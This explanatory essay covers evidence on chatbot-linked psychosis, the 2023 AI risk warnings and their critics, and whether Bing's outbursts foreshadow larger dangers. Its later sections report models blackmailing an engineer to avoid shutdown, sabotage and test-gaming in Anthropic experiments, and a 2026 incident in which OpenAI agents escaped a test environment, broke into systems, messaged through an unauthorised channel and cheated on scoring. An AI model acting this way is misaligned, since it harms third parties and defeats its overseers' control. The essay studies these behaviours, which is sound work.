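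In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use (61%) were in their first episode, compared with 18% of those who had used a chatbot harmlessly. Most of the 28 had been treated for psychiatric problems before, 25 of them with medication. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 cases it seemed to have amplified existing symptoms. News reports often describe a user as having no history of psychosis, but such a user may still have been treated for depression or anxiety for years.

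Men made up 68% of the 28 patients with harmful use but 88% of those with harmless use, so the records are not evidence that men are especially vulnerable. In the Danish study, 39% of the affected patients were women.

Evidence from outside the clinic is weaker. Clark quotes Fang and colleagues' finding that people who tended strongly to become emotionally attached ended the trial lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. These results were exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after the fact. The kind of chatbot may matter less than one might expect. Tech Policy Press cites interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half of whom had first used a chatbot for practical tasks.

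The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or feeling less alone, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The similar counts of 32 and 38 don't show that benefits and harms are equally common, because clinicians have more reason to record a problem than a pleasant chat.

### A study that could settle the size of the effect

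The existing trials are far too small to detect the gravest harms. International studies suggest that roughly three people in 10,000 develop a psychotic illness each year. Fang and colleagues studied 981 people for four weeks, so they could expect about 0.02 cases and would almost certainly have seen none even if ChatGPT had doubled the risk. By the usual rules for designing trials, reliably detecting a doubling over a year would take about 78,000 people in each of two groups. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 5.5 million in each.

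No university could recruit that many people, but a company with 900 million weekly users could. Companies often release new models in stages. If OpenAI gave a safer version to a random half of its users a few months before the rest, researchers could compare what happened to the two groups. The second group would keep the version it already had, so the study wouldn't require exposing anyone to a chatbot designed to be harmful. Researchers would also need to know who was later admitted to hospital or died. Denmark's national health registers, for example, could supply this if users agreed to have their records linked, but Denmark alone has too few people to reveal a small effect.

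Such a trial would measure the difference between two chatbots, but not how people would fare without one. Few users would agree to be randomly assigned to give up their chatbot for a year.

A cheaper study would compare the chat logs of people who became psychotic with those of similar people who didn't, covering the months before the illness began. This would provide the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. As a partial step, psychiatrists in San Francisco and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records to see how chatbot use affected the course of their illness, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Because everyone in the study will be a patient, it can't show how often healthy people have similar conversations and stay well.

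Any result will also become outdated quickly. A trial that began with GPT-4o in 2024 would by now have estimated the risk from a model that OpenAI has retired. The research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, although they sometimes still responded poorly when suicide came up in fiction or roleplay.

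## What did AI experts warn of in 2023, and who disagreed?

Nobody had these figures in March 2023. The public evidence about chatbots and their users was mostly transcripts of conversations with Bing and, at the end of the month, a newspaper story about a death in Belgium. Between March and July, some of the best-known AI researchers issued a series of public warnings, but only one of the main warnings was chiefly about chatbots already in use.

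### The pause letter

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute had planned to keep the letter private while it collected signatures, but a copy leaked on social media, and the letter reached the news about a week after its official date.

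The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly. Developers would spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, to make sure systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

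The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives much of the reasoning for the pause. The institute believed that the companies would like to slow down but each feared falling behind the others, so only a joint pause could work. It proposed measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

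The pause would not have changed ChatGPT or Bing, because it applied only to training new and larger models. The risks named in the letter were propaganda, the loss of jobs, machines that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter does not mention how a chatbot might harm the person talking to it, though its list of measures for governments includes "liability for AI-caused harm". In the FAQ, the institute added one sentence about a person who had died by suicide after a conversation with a "GPT clone".

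The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Counts of the signatures range from 1,100 to 50,000. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave more than 30,000 a year later, and the letter's own page now shows 31,810. Those figures fit a list that grew quickly and then levelled off, but Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total above 50,000 within two months. The difference probably comes from checking, as the larger figure may well count everyone who filled in the form, and the smaller ones only the people the institute had confirmed. The institute tightened its procedures after pranksters added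 false names to the leaked copy, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

### The Leuven letter on manipulative AI

On 31 March a group of academics led by Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an open letter titled *We are not ready for manipulative AI*. They were responding to the death of the man the press called Pierre.

The Leuven group's main argument was that people react emotionally to a realistic conversation even when they know they are talking to a machine. Weizenbaum had noticed the same thing in the 1960s. If this is true, a label telling users that they are talking to an AI won't protect them. The group said that such labels, then the European Union's main plan for chatbots, were not enough. They asked for public information campaigns, research and stronger legal protection. Until new laws arrived, they wanted authorities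 to use data protection and consumer law and, if necessary, to ban particular systems temporarily.

Unlike the six-month pause, a ban on particular systems could have applied to the app Pierre used. But the Leuven letter got far less attention.

Some people supported both letters. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wrote about Pierre's death a few days later and asked readers to sign a letter on manipulative AI. He had predicted such a death in *Wired* the previous December. He thought the cause was "murky" and Pierre was clearly already vulnerable, but he expected more incidents, perhaps hundreds or thousands. Even so, he ranked bad psychiatric advice from chatbots below misinformation, cybercrime and unemployment as a danger to society.

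### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter, because he didn't want to publicly criticise companies while he worked for one.

He worried first about a flood of false pictures and text, and then about jobs. His larger fear was of machines more intelligent than people, which he had once thought were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because of how digital systems learn. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging weights. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. He said companies shouldn't build larger systems until they understood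 whether they could control them.

Hinton also linked this fear to conversation. He argued that a system trained on everything people have written would have learned how to manipulate them, and could persuade them to do what it wanted without any physical power. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* reports that he has continued to make this argument. Hinton sees persuasion as one of the ways a machine might take control, so the article goes too far when it concludes that the real danger he sees is "smooth-talking systems" and not killer robots.

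### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not propose a pause, law or deadline.

The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about everything else could sign it. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explains that it can be hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures on the first day. (This is the same Kevin Roose whom Bing had urged to leave his wife.)

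Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, as did the chief executives of three companies building AI systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. IT Brew (2023) also lists Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who had told Roose three months earlier that Bing's problems would have been impossible to find in a laboratory. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact to avoid the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

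The press release specifies "advanced, future AI systems". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that malicious use and misinformation were immediate risks that also needed attention, but he didn't mention chatbots' effects on their users. O'Brien, the reporter whom Bing had compared to Hitler, wrote in his Associated Press story on the statement that worries about AI outsmarting people had grown with the new generation of chatbots. He is probably right about the timing, but that doesn't mean the signatories saw Bing's insults as early signs of extinction.

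### Bengio's argument

A sentence signed by hundreds of people can't include much of an argument, but Bengio published his own. In an essay of April 2023 he explained that he had signed the pause letter because systems like GPT-4 could now trick a person into thinking they were talking to another human being. In a second essay in May, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he moved on to future systems and reasoned roughly as follows:

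1. The brain is a biological machine, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it can read far more, copy itself and share what it learns.
3. If such a system pursued goals of its own, and those goals did not fully include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm.
4. Somebody could therefore build a dangerous system, by accident or on purpose, as soon as researchers knew how to build a superintelligent one.

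Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Bengio worries that nobody knows how to specify human well-being precisely enough for a machine to pursue it, and that avoiding being switched off would help a system achieve almost any goal. In July he told a US Senate committee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He asked for regulation and much more safety research.

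| Warning | What it asked for | Chatbots' effects on users | Future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | A six-month halt to training models above GPT-4 | Absent, apart from one sentence in the FAQ | Main subject, with jobs and propaganda |
| Leuven letter, March | Legal protection against manipulative AI | Main subject | Not the focus |
| Hinton, May | No larger systems until people know whether they can control them | Manipulation in general | Main subject |
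| Statement on AI Risk, May | Priority for preventing extinction | Absent | Only subject |
| Bengio, April to July | Regulation and safety research | Chatbots that pass for human | Main subject |

### Why people signed the pause letter

The letter's text is a poor guide to what its signatories believed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of the earliest signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through questionnaires.

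Almost nobody who signed the letter had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory really expected one, and the roboticist Alan Winfield said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one person admitted to not having read the whole letter. But they shared a belief that companies were releasing AI too fast, and the letter was a convenient way to get the attention they wanted from developers, regulators or the public.

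Most of them did not expect the apocalypse either, though a few shared the letter's concern about human survival. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. But many were more worried about problems they could already see, such as misinformation, fraud and especially the effect on jobs, which most of them mentioned.

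Several signatories were also worried about people becoming attached to chatbots. Perilli said that humans had not changed since ELIZA, but that AI had become far more powerful. Camilo Rojas, who works on wearable devices at MIT, objected to products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach". He said that people form strong bonds with coaches, and that such a product could unintentionally affect someone's mood or relationships. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, mentioned the death in Belgium. These concerns are missing from the text they signed.

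The study received 37 replies to 143 emails, so it can't show how common any view was among the 30,000 signatories. The students wrote to people with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from their own university, and Struckman and Kupiec call the sampling bias "unabashed". The most worried signatories may have been less likely to reply, or more likely. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with all of it.

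### How likely did AI researchers think extinction was?

People sign open letters they agree with, so a survey is a better way to find out what AI researchers think. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people.

In response to one question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 5%. The mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high numbers.

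Other respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than that of the broader question. The different wording presumably made a particular disaster easier to picture. The same survey contains an even larger gap. Respondents gave a combined estimate of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*.

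The 5% is therefore better evidence that respondents were uneasy than that they had calculated the risk. They could also have been thinking of a future in which people survive but lose all power, so the figure isn't a forecast of extinction alone.

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, thought there was at least a 10% risk of AI ending human control of the world. Even if nobody who ignored the survey shared that view, which is unlikely, the lower figure would still be about 6% of the researchers contacted. That would be a surprising number of specialists to think this about their own field. But about two-thirds of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

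### The objection that present harms matter more

The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. The name compares a language model to a parrot because it strings words together without understanding them. Within days of the letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype".

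Critics of the warnings argued that imaginary future risks were drawing attention away from harms that companies were already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They called for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products produce.

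The institute replied in its FAQ that the two kinds of concern were "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported several measures against present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich later tested part of the dispute in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate ones such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that the warnings distract the public, but it doesn't show whether they distract legislators, who have limited time to consider bills.

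Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's language. They wrote that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" deceive people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the text. Users then trust the output too much and blame the machine for things its makers should answer for.

This objection has more to do with what happened to chatbot users than anything in the letter does. When a chatbot claims to be sentient, as LaMDA did to Blake Lemoine, reports that chatbots are digital minds can only make the claim more believable. But people can attribute a mind to a chatbot without such reports, as ELIZA's users did. A chatbot's design, including whether it claims to have feelings, probably matters more than the wording of open letters.

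Gebru and colleagues did not mention Pierre either, though *La Libre* had published his story three days earlier. Both sides were arguing about AI and society, and neither account fitted the case of a lonely man talking to an app very well.

Some objectors thought the outlook was better than the letter implied. In July, BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a letter in which more than 1,300 people called AI a force for good. According to Fortune (2023), BCS considered the pause unrealistic and thought it "played into the hands of bad actors", presumably because they would carry on while everyone else stopped.

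### LeCun, Ng and the charge of exaggeration

A week after the pause letter appeared, LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, held an online discussion called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. Both wanted governments to regulate products but not research. Ng said that only governments could enforce a pause, and that having them halt a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent.

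The first of LeCun's two arguments was technical. He said language models learned from text alone, had little grasp of the physical world and could not plan, so human-level AI would require new designs. Engineers could not make those designs safe before they existed, he argued, just as no one could have made jet travel safe before the jet engine was invented. This argument has since weakened, because models descended from GPT-4 now plan and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

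LeCun also argues that, however fast AI progresses, intelligence is different from the wish to dominate. In his view, people want power because evolution made them social animals, and a machine would want it only if somebody built it that way.

Russell had already offered an answer to this in his book *Human Compatible*. A robot that has to fetch coffee has no wish to dominate anyone, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. LeCun replies that engineers will give machines safe goals and fixed limits, and will correct their mistakes as they go, as they do with other technologies. The two men agree that a badly specified goal would be dangerous. They disagree about how hard it is to specify a good one, and about whether people would get a second chance after a failure. (Whether chatbot conversations tell us anything about this is the subject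 of the next section.)

### Did the companies want rules that favoured them?

Oddly, the chief executives who signed the Statement on AI Risk were warning about their own products. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Strict rules would be expensive for small competitors but affordable for Google. LeCun similarly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulation that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

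There is some evidence for this. Two weeks before he signed the statement, Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. *Time* later reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. A company that wanted strict rules for everyone would be unlikely to do both.

Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which doesn't fit the idea of a plot by big companies. Bengio, a university professor, also had nothing obvious to gain from licences. Meta, LeCun's employer, had a stake too, because it was giving away its models and licensing would have restricted them. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or he may have come to think the rules would hurt OpenAI more than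 its rivals.

The companies' motives are a reason to examine their proposals closely. They don't determine whether the risk is real, since a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

### From a pause to "pacing"

No major developer announced a pause. Musk registered xAI in the same month as the letter, and it released Grok in November 2023. Six months after the letter, The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, had not expected companies to stop. He thought they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

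In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre complained that companies admitted the risks but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. By then the institute was asking governments to require audits, registration of large collections of computing power, and licences that depended on proof of safety. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had meanwhile made a voluntary promise to the White House to test their models before release.

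In response, governments at a summit in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI's risks, and Bengio became its chair. The assessment brought the two sets of concerns closer together. Its 2026 edition covers companion chatbots as well as biological weapons and loss of control, and the news coverage included a story headlined *AI chatbots are not your friends, experts warn*.

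Later statements mostly addressed one concern or the other. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards, and the institute's website has since shown more than 134,000.

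That December, Psychiatric Times (2025) published the *Open Letter to Protect Kids from AI Companions*, which about 1,200 people had signed, many of them mental health professionals. The letter warns that these products "learn what keeps a child hooked" and calls for safeguards from lawmakers and companies. It resembles the Leuven letter much more than the Statement on AI Risk, but by this time its signatories could point to a long list of lawsuits.

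Sceptics were still objecting in November 2025, when 73 scientists asked the European Commission to withdraw a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning within a year. According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), they complained that the claim came from technology executives' marketing rather than scientific evidence.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Amodei had signed, organised a new statement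 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it.

Amodei gave details that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", essentially what Ng had said three years earlier. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and the longest wait he suggested is about half as long as the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

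## Is a disturbing conversation evidence of the larger dangers?

Most of the 2023 warnings were about future systems, whereas the chatbots in the disturbing conversations could do little except write text. Some people connected the two soon after Bing's launch. They saw Bing as an early and fairly harmless case of a problem that would become serious once AI systems were more powerful. In steps, their argument is roughly this:

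1. Microsoft and OpenAI did not intend Bing to threaten people or declare its love for them.
2. Neither testing nor caution stopped Microsoft from releasing it.
3. Developers use similar methods to shape more capable systems.
4. Unintended behaviour will therefore recur in systems that can do much more damage.

Holden Karnofsky made a cautious version of this argument in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* at the end of February 2023. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had written a lot about AI catastrophe. His answer to whether Bing was a first sign of such a catastrophe was "yes and no". He thought Bing was probably acting out a kind of story from its training text, and that it posed no risk of catastrophe itself. But he was troubled that companies were spending huge sums on training networks and could then only guess why one turned out polite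 and another hostile. "You just don't know what you just made," he wrote. He feared that competition for customers would one day lead a company to rush out something far more powerful that it understood no better.

The forum post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* was much less cautious. Its author, who admitted to being "mostly speculative", thought Bing was extremely intelligent, found its character "extremely suspicious" and doubted that Microsoft had created that character on purpose. The author had no status to lose, and hoped that one person panicking in public would make it respectable for others to worry.

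### Was the behaviour unintended?

Microsoft plainly didn't want Bing's outbursts, but some of the later cases that people cite reflect companies' own choices. Meta's staff had approved rules that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children, and xAI had instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Those cases are mainly evidence of bad decisions, which would be worrying even if companies had perfect control over their models. The flattering GPT-4o update supports the argument better, because OpenAI wanted replies that people liked and ended up with a model that urged them to act on impulse.

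Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knows exactly why Bing behaved as it did, a fact Karnofsky called "central, and disturbing". Microsoft blamed long conversations and the tone of its users, but neither explains why ChatGPT was so much calmer. A reader who later commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 1 Sydney and Bing*, a collection of the cases, found it "infuriating" that the companies had offered no explanation at all, which isn't quite fair. But the companies may have known more than they published, and the argument holds only if they didn't know why Bing behaved this way.

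METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since listed what investigators should find out when AI agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*: which safeguards were active, whether the system took steps to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would deal with the cause. Microsoft published very little of this information about Bing.

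### Does a careless launch predict a dangerous one?

80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023) mostly argues against using Bing's chatbot as an example of the larger dangers of AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, had reason to welcome the example, though, because it considers an AI catastrophe possible and encourages people to work on preventing one.

The article accepts that Microsoft tested Bing badly, perhaps because it wanted to launch before Google. But it compares the result to *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a video game notorious for its bugs on release in 2014. The article speculates that companies would take more care as their systems became more dangerous. On that view, a company that releases a rude chatbot hasn't shown that it would release something that could kill people.

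This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the company knows which of its systems are dangerous. 80,000 Hours considered it unlikely but possible that someone would build a very dangerous system by accident, in which case the common habit of launching too early would matter a great deal.

### Does a threat reveal a goal?

The gravest warnings concern systems that pursue goals. Like Russell's coffee robot, such a system would have reason to preserve itself, and 80,000 Hours adds that it would also have reason to gain power. The article's author doubted that Bing had goals in this sense. (The author also wasn't sure exactly what "having a goal" means, and counted that vagueness against the whole argument about power-seeking.)

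Bing's statement "I want to be free" is poor evidence of a goal when the user has just asked for an unfiltered shadow self. Bing also had no means of doing most of what it described, such as stealing nuclear secrets. Its hidden instructions, which McGregor reproduces, include the line that Sydney's "action is limited to the chatbox".

A system's actions are better evidence of a goal than its statements. If it has a goal, it should keep working towards the same result in different situations and find another route when something blocks the first. Bing's romance with Roose partly meets this test, since the chatbot came back to love after he tried to talk about films, programming languages and rakes. But the romance lasted for one conversation, and Bing kept nothing between sessions that could have continued it.

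The fact that users often steered the conversation is a weaker defence than it seems, because a maker doesn't have much control over a chatbot if a stranger can talk it out of its instructions in an evening. McGregor did more than most to demystify Roose's transcript, but still ended by hoping for effective controls wherever people give power to "such fickle and brittle systems".

Developers now connect models to tools, using software that treats the model's text as commands and runs them. A model used this way is called an agent. If an agent acts out a story, its actions can have real consequences, as Karnofsky noted in passing in 2023.

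*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this from Anthropic. In earlier tests, researchers had given models from several companies tools and put them in invented situations that posed an ethical dilemma. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction would. When they gave the AI in one such test another name, it misbehaved significantly more often, presumably because the new name took the model further from the character it had learned to play. Training Claude on invented stories about well-behaved AIs made it misbehave less. So the improvisation theory, which makes Bing look less sinister, may also explain how an agent can do harm without having any lasting goal.

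### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Microsoft made Bing's outbursts much rarer by limiting the number of turns in a conversation, and critics of the argument can fairly point out how easy that was. Karnofsky had expected Bing to become less weird. He warned that changing an AI's behaviour is easy but "might even provide false reassurance", because the visible problem can disappear while its cause remains.

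Kutasov and colleagues tested a version of this worry. They took Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in invented situations. Then they gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a similar chance to misbehave | 15% |
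| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the advice conversations used only about a twenty-eighth as much text and were quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did best in separate audits of its behaviour. Training on situations like those in the test lowered the test score without making the model behave better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

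Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, on situations like those in the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The same research also makes it harder to infer how a model will act from how it talks. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. That was enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not prepare models to act using tools. If polite conversation is a poor guide to how a model will behave with tools, rude conversation probably is too.

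Other findings suggest that developers can't easily predict what a model will learn from its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical final training adopted different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on earlier. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

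But the advice conversations show that failures don't have to recur. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure in another model. Claude found methods that worked on benchmarks. Kutasov and colleagues warn against trusting success on a benchmark, but the study partly addresses this problem by including evaluations that Claude never saw during its search.

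Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly in artificial situations. It supports the conclusion that unintended behaviour can recur in new situations and that a good result on a familiar test does not rule it out. This conclusion is weaker than the original argument's.

### The agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and described dangerous actions "that no human directed".

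This is far better evidence for the argument than Bing was, because the agents acted rather than just writing about it. It also counts against the guess that companies take more care with more dangerous systems, because OpenAI was testing for a dangerous ability with weaker safeguards than it used in its public products. An internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff decided the test could continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI did become more careful afterwards, pausing some training and delaying a model.

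The July incident probably had a different cause from Bing's behavior, though. The most common theory is that Bing had too little of the training that makes a chatbot polite. OpenAI found that its agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers elsewhere, and that earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for similar tricks. Karnofsky had worried about goals arising from "ambitious, trial-and-error based development", but he thought Bing's training left little room for that. He was probably right about Bing. A company could have fixed everything wrong with Bing and still had the July incident.

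The agents' behaviour does look more like the pursuit of a goal. They worked for days and found new routes when something blocked them. Some even collected access they didn't need for their own task, because it might be useful to the group, which is close to the pattern 80,000 Hours described. But most of the agents already had the right answer. They kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI scored the test, and they gained nothing by it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* raises the possibility that AI systems will fail by being "a hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal, and some of the agents' behaviour fits that description too. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

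OpenAI later found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could make such break-ins over a hundred times less likely, so the incident doesn't show how a released product would behave. An agent told to attack one piece of software is also unusually likely to attack another. Most of the account comes from OpenAI, though two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined the week from 7 to 13 July.

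California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models also broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the company's models, one of them a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The incidents at other companies may help OpenAI in court, but they strengthen the argument that AI poses larger dangers, because one company's carelessness no longer seems a sufficient explanation.

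### How far should a transcript change anyone's mind?

A reader can weigh a transcript with the same rule the simulated chatbot user followed. The reader takes the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that public outbursts like Bing's had a 50% chance of happening if Microsoft couldn't reliably predict or control its chatbot, and a 2% chance if it could. The outbursts then multiply the odds that it couldn't by 25, so someone who started at 50% should end up at about 96%.

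Disturbing conversations are only weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, because a hastily trained chatbot would write much the same messages whether or not engineers went on to prevent the catastrophe. If the transcripts were 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, someone who started at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should raise that estimate to about 5.9%.

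These likelihoods are all invented, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Bing's transcripts are strong evidence of weak control and fair evidence of commercial haste, though the ignored complaints from India are better evidence of haste. The transcripts barely affect the probability of catastrophe. The multiplier for sentience and hostile intent is close to 1, since a model can write about loneliness or revenge simply because people have written so much about both. The July incident deserves a larger multiplier for the catastrophe claim than the Bing transcripts do, but nobody has a sound way to calculate it.

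Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Bing "blatantly, aggressively misaligned" in February 2023. In November 2025, he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. His worry can't have depended much on chatbots behaving like Bing, because it continued after they stopped.

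### Do vivid conversations distract from worse problems?

In 2023, one comment in the forum discussion *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* called Bing "a great educational lesson", because the chatbot couldn't do much harm but made it easy to imagine one that could. The discussion also included the opposite possibility, that people would remember Bing as a problem Microsoft had fixed and conclude there was "nothing to worry about".

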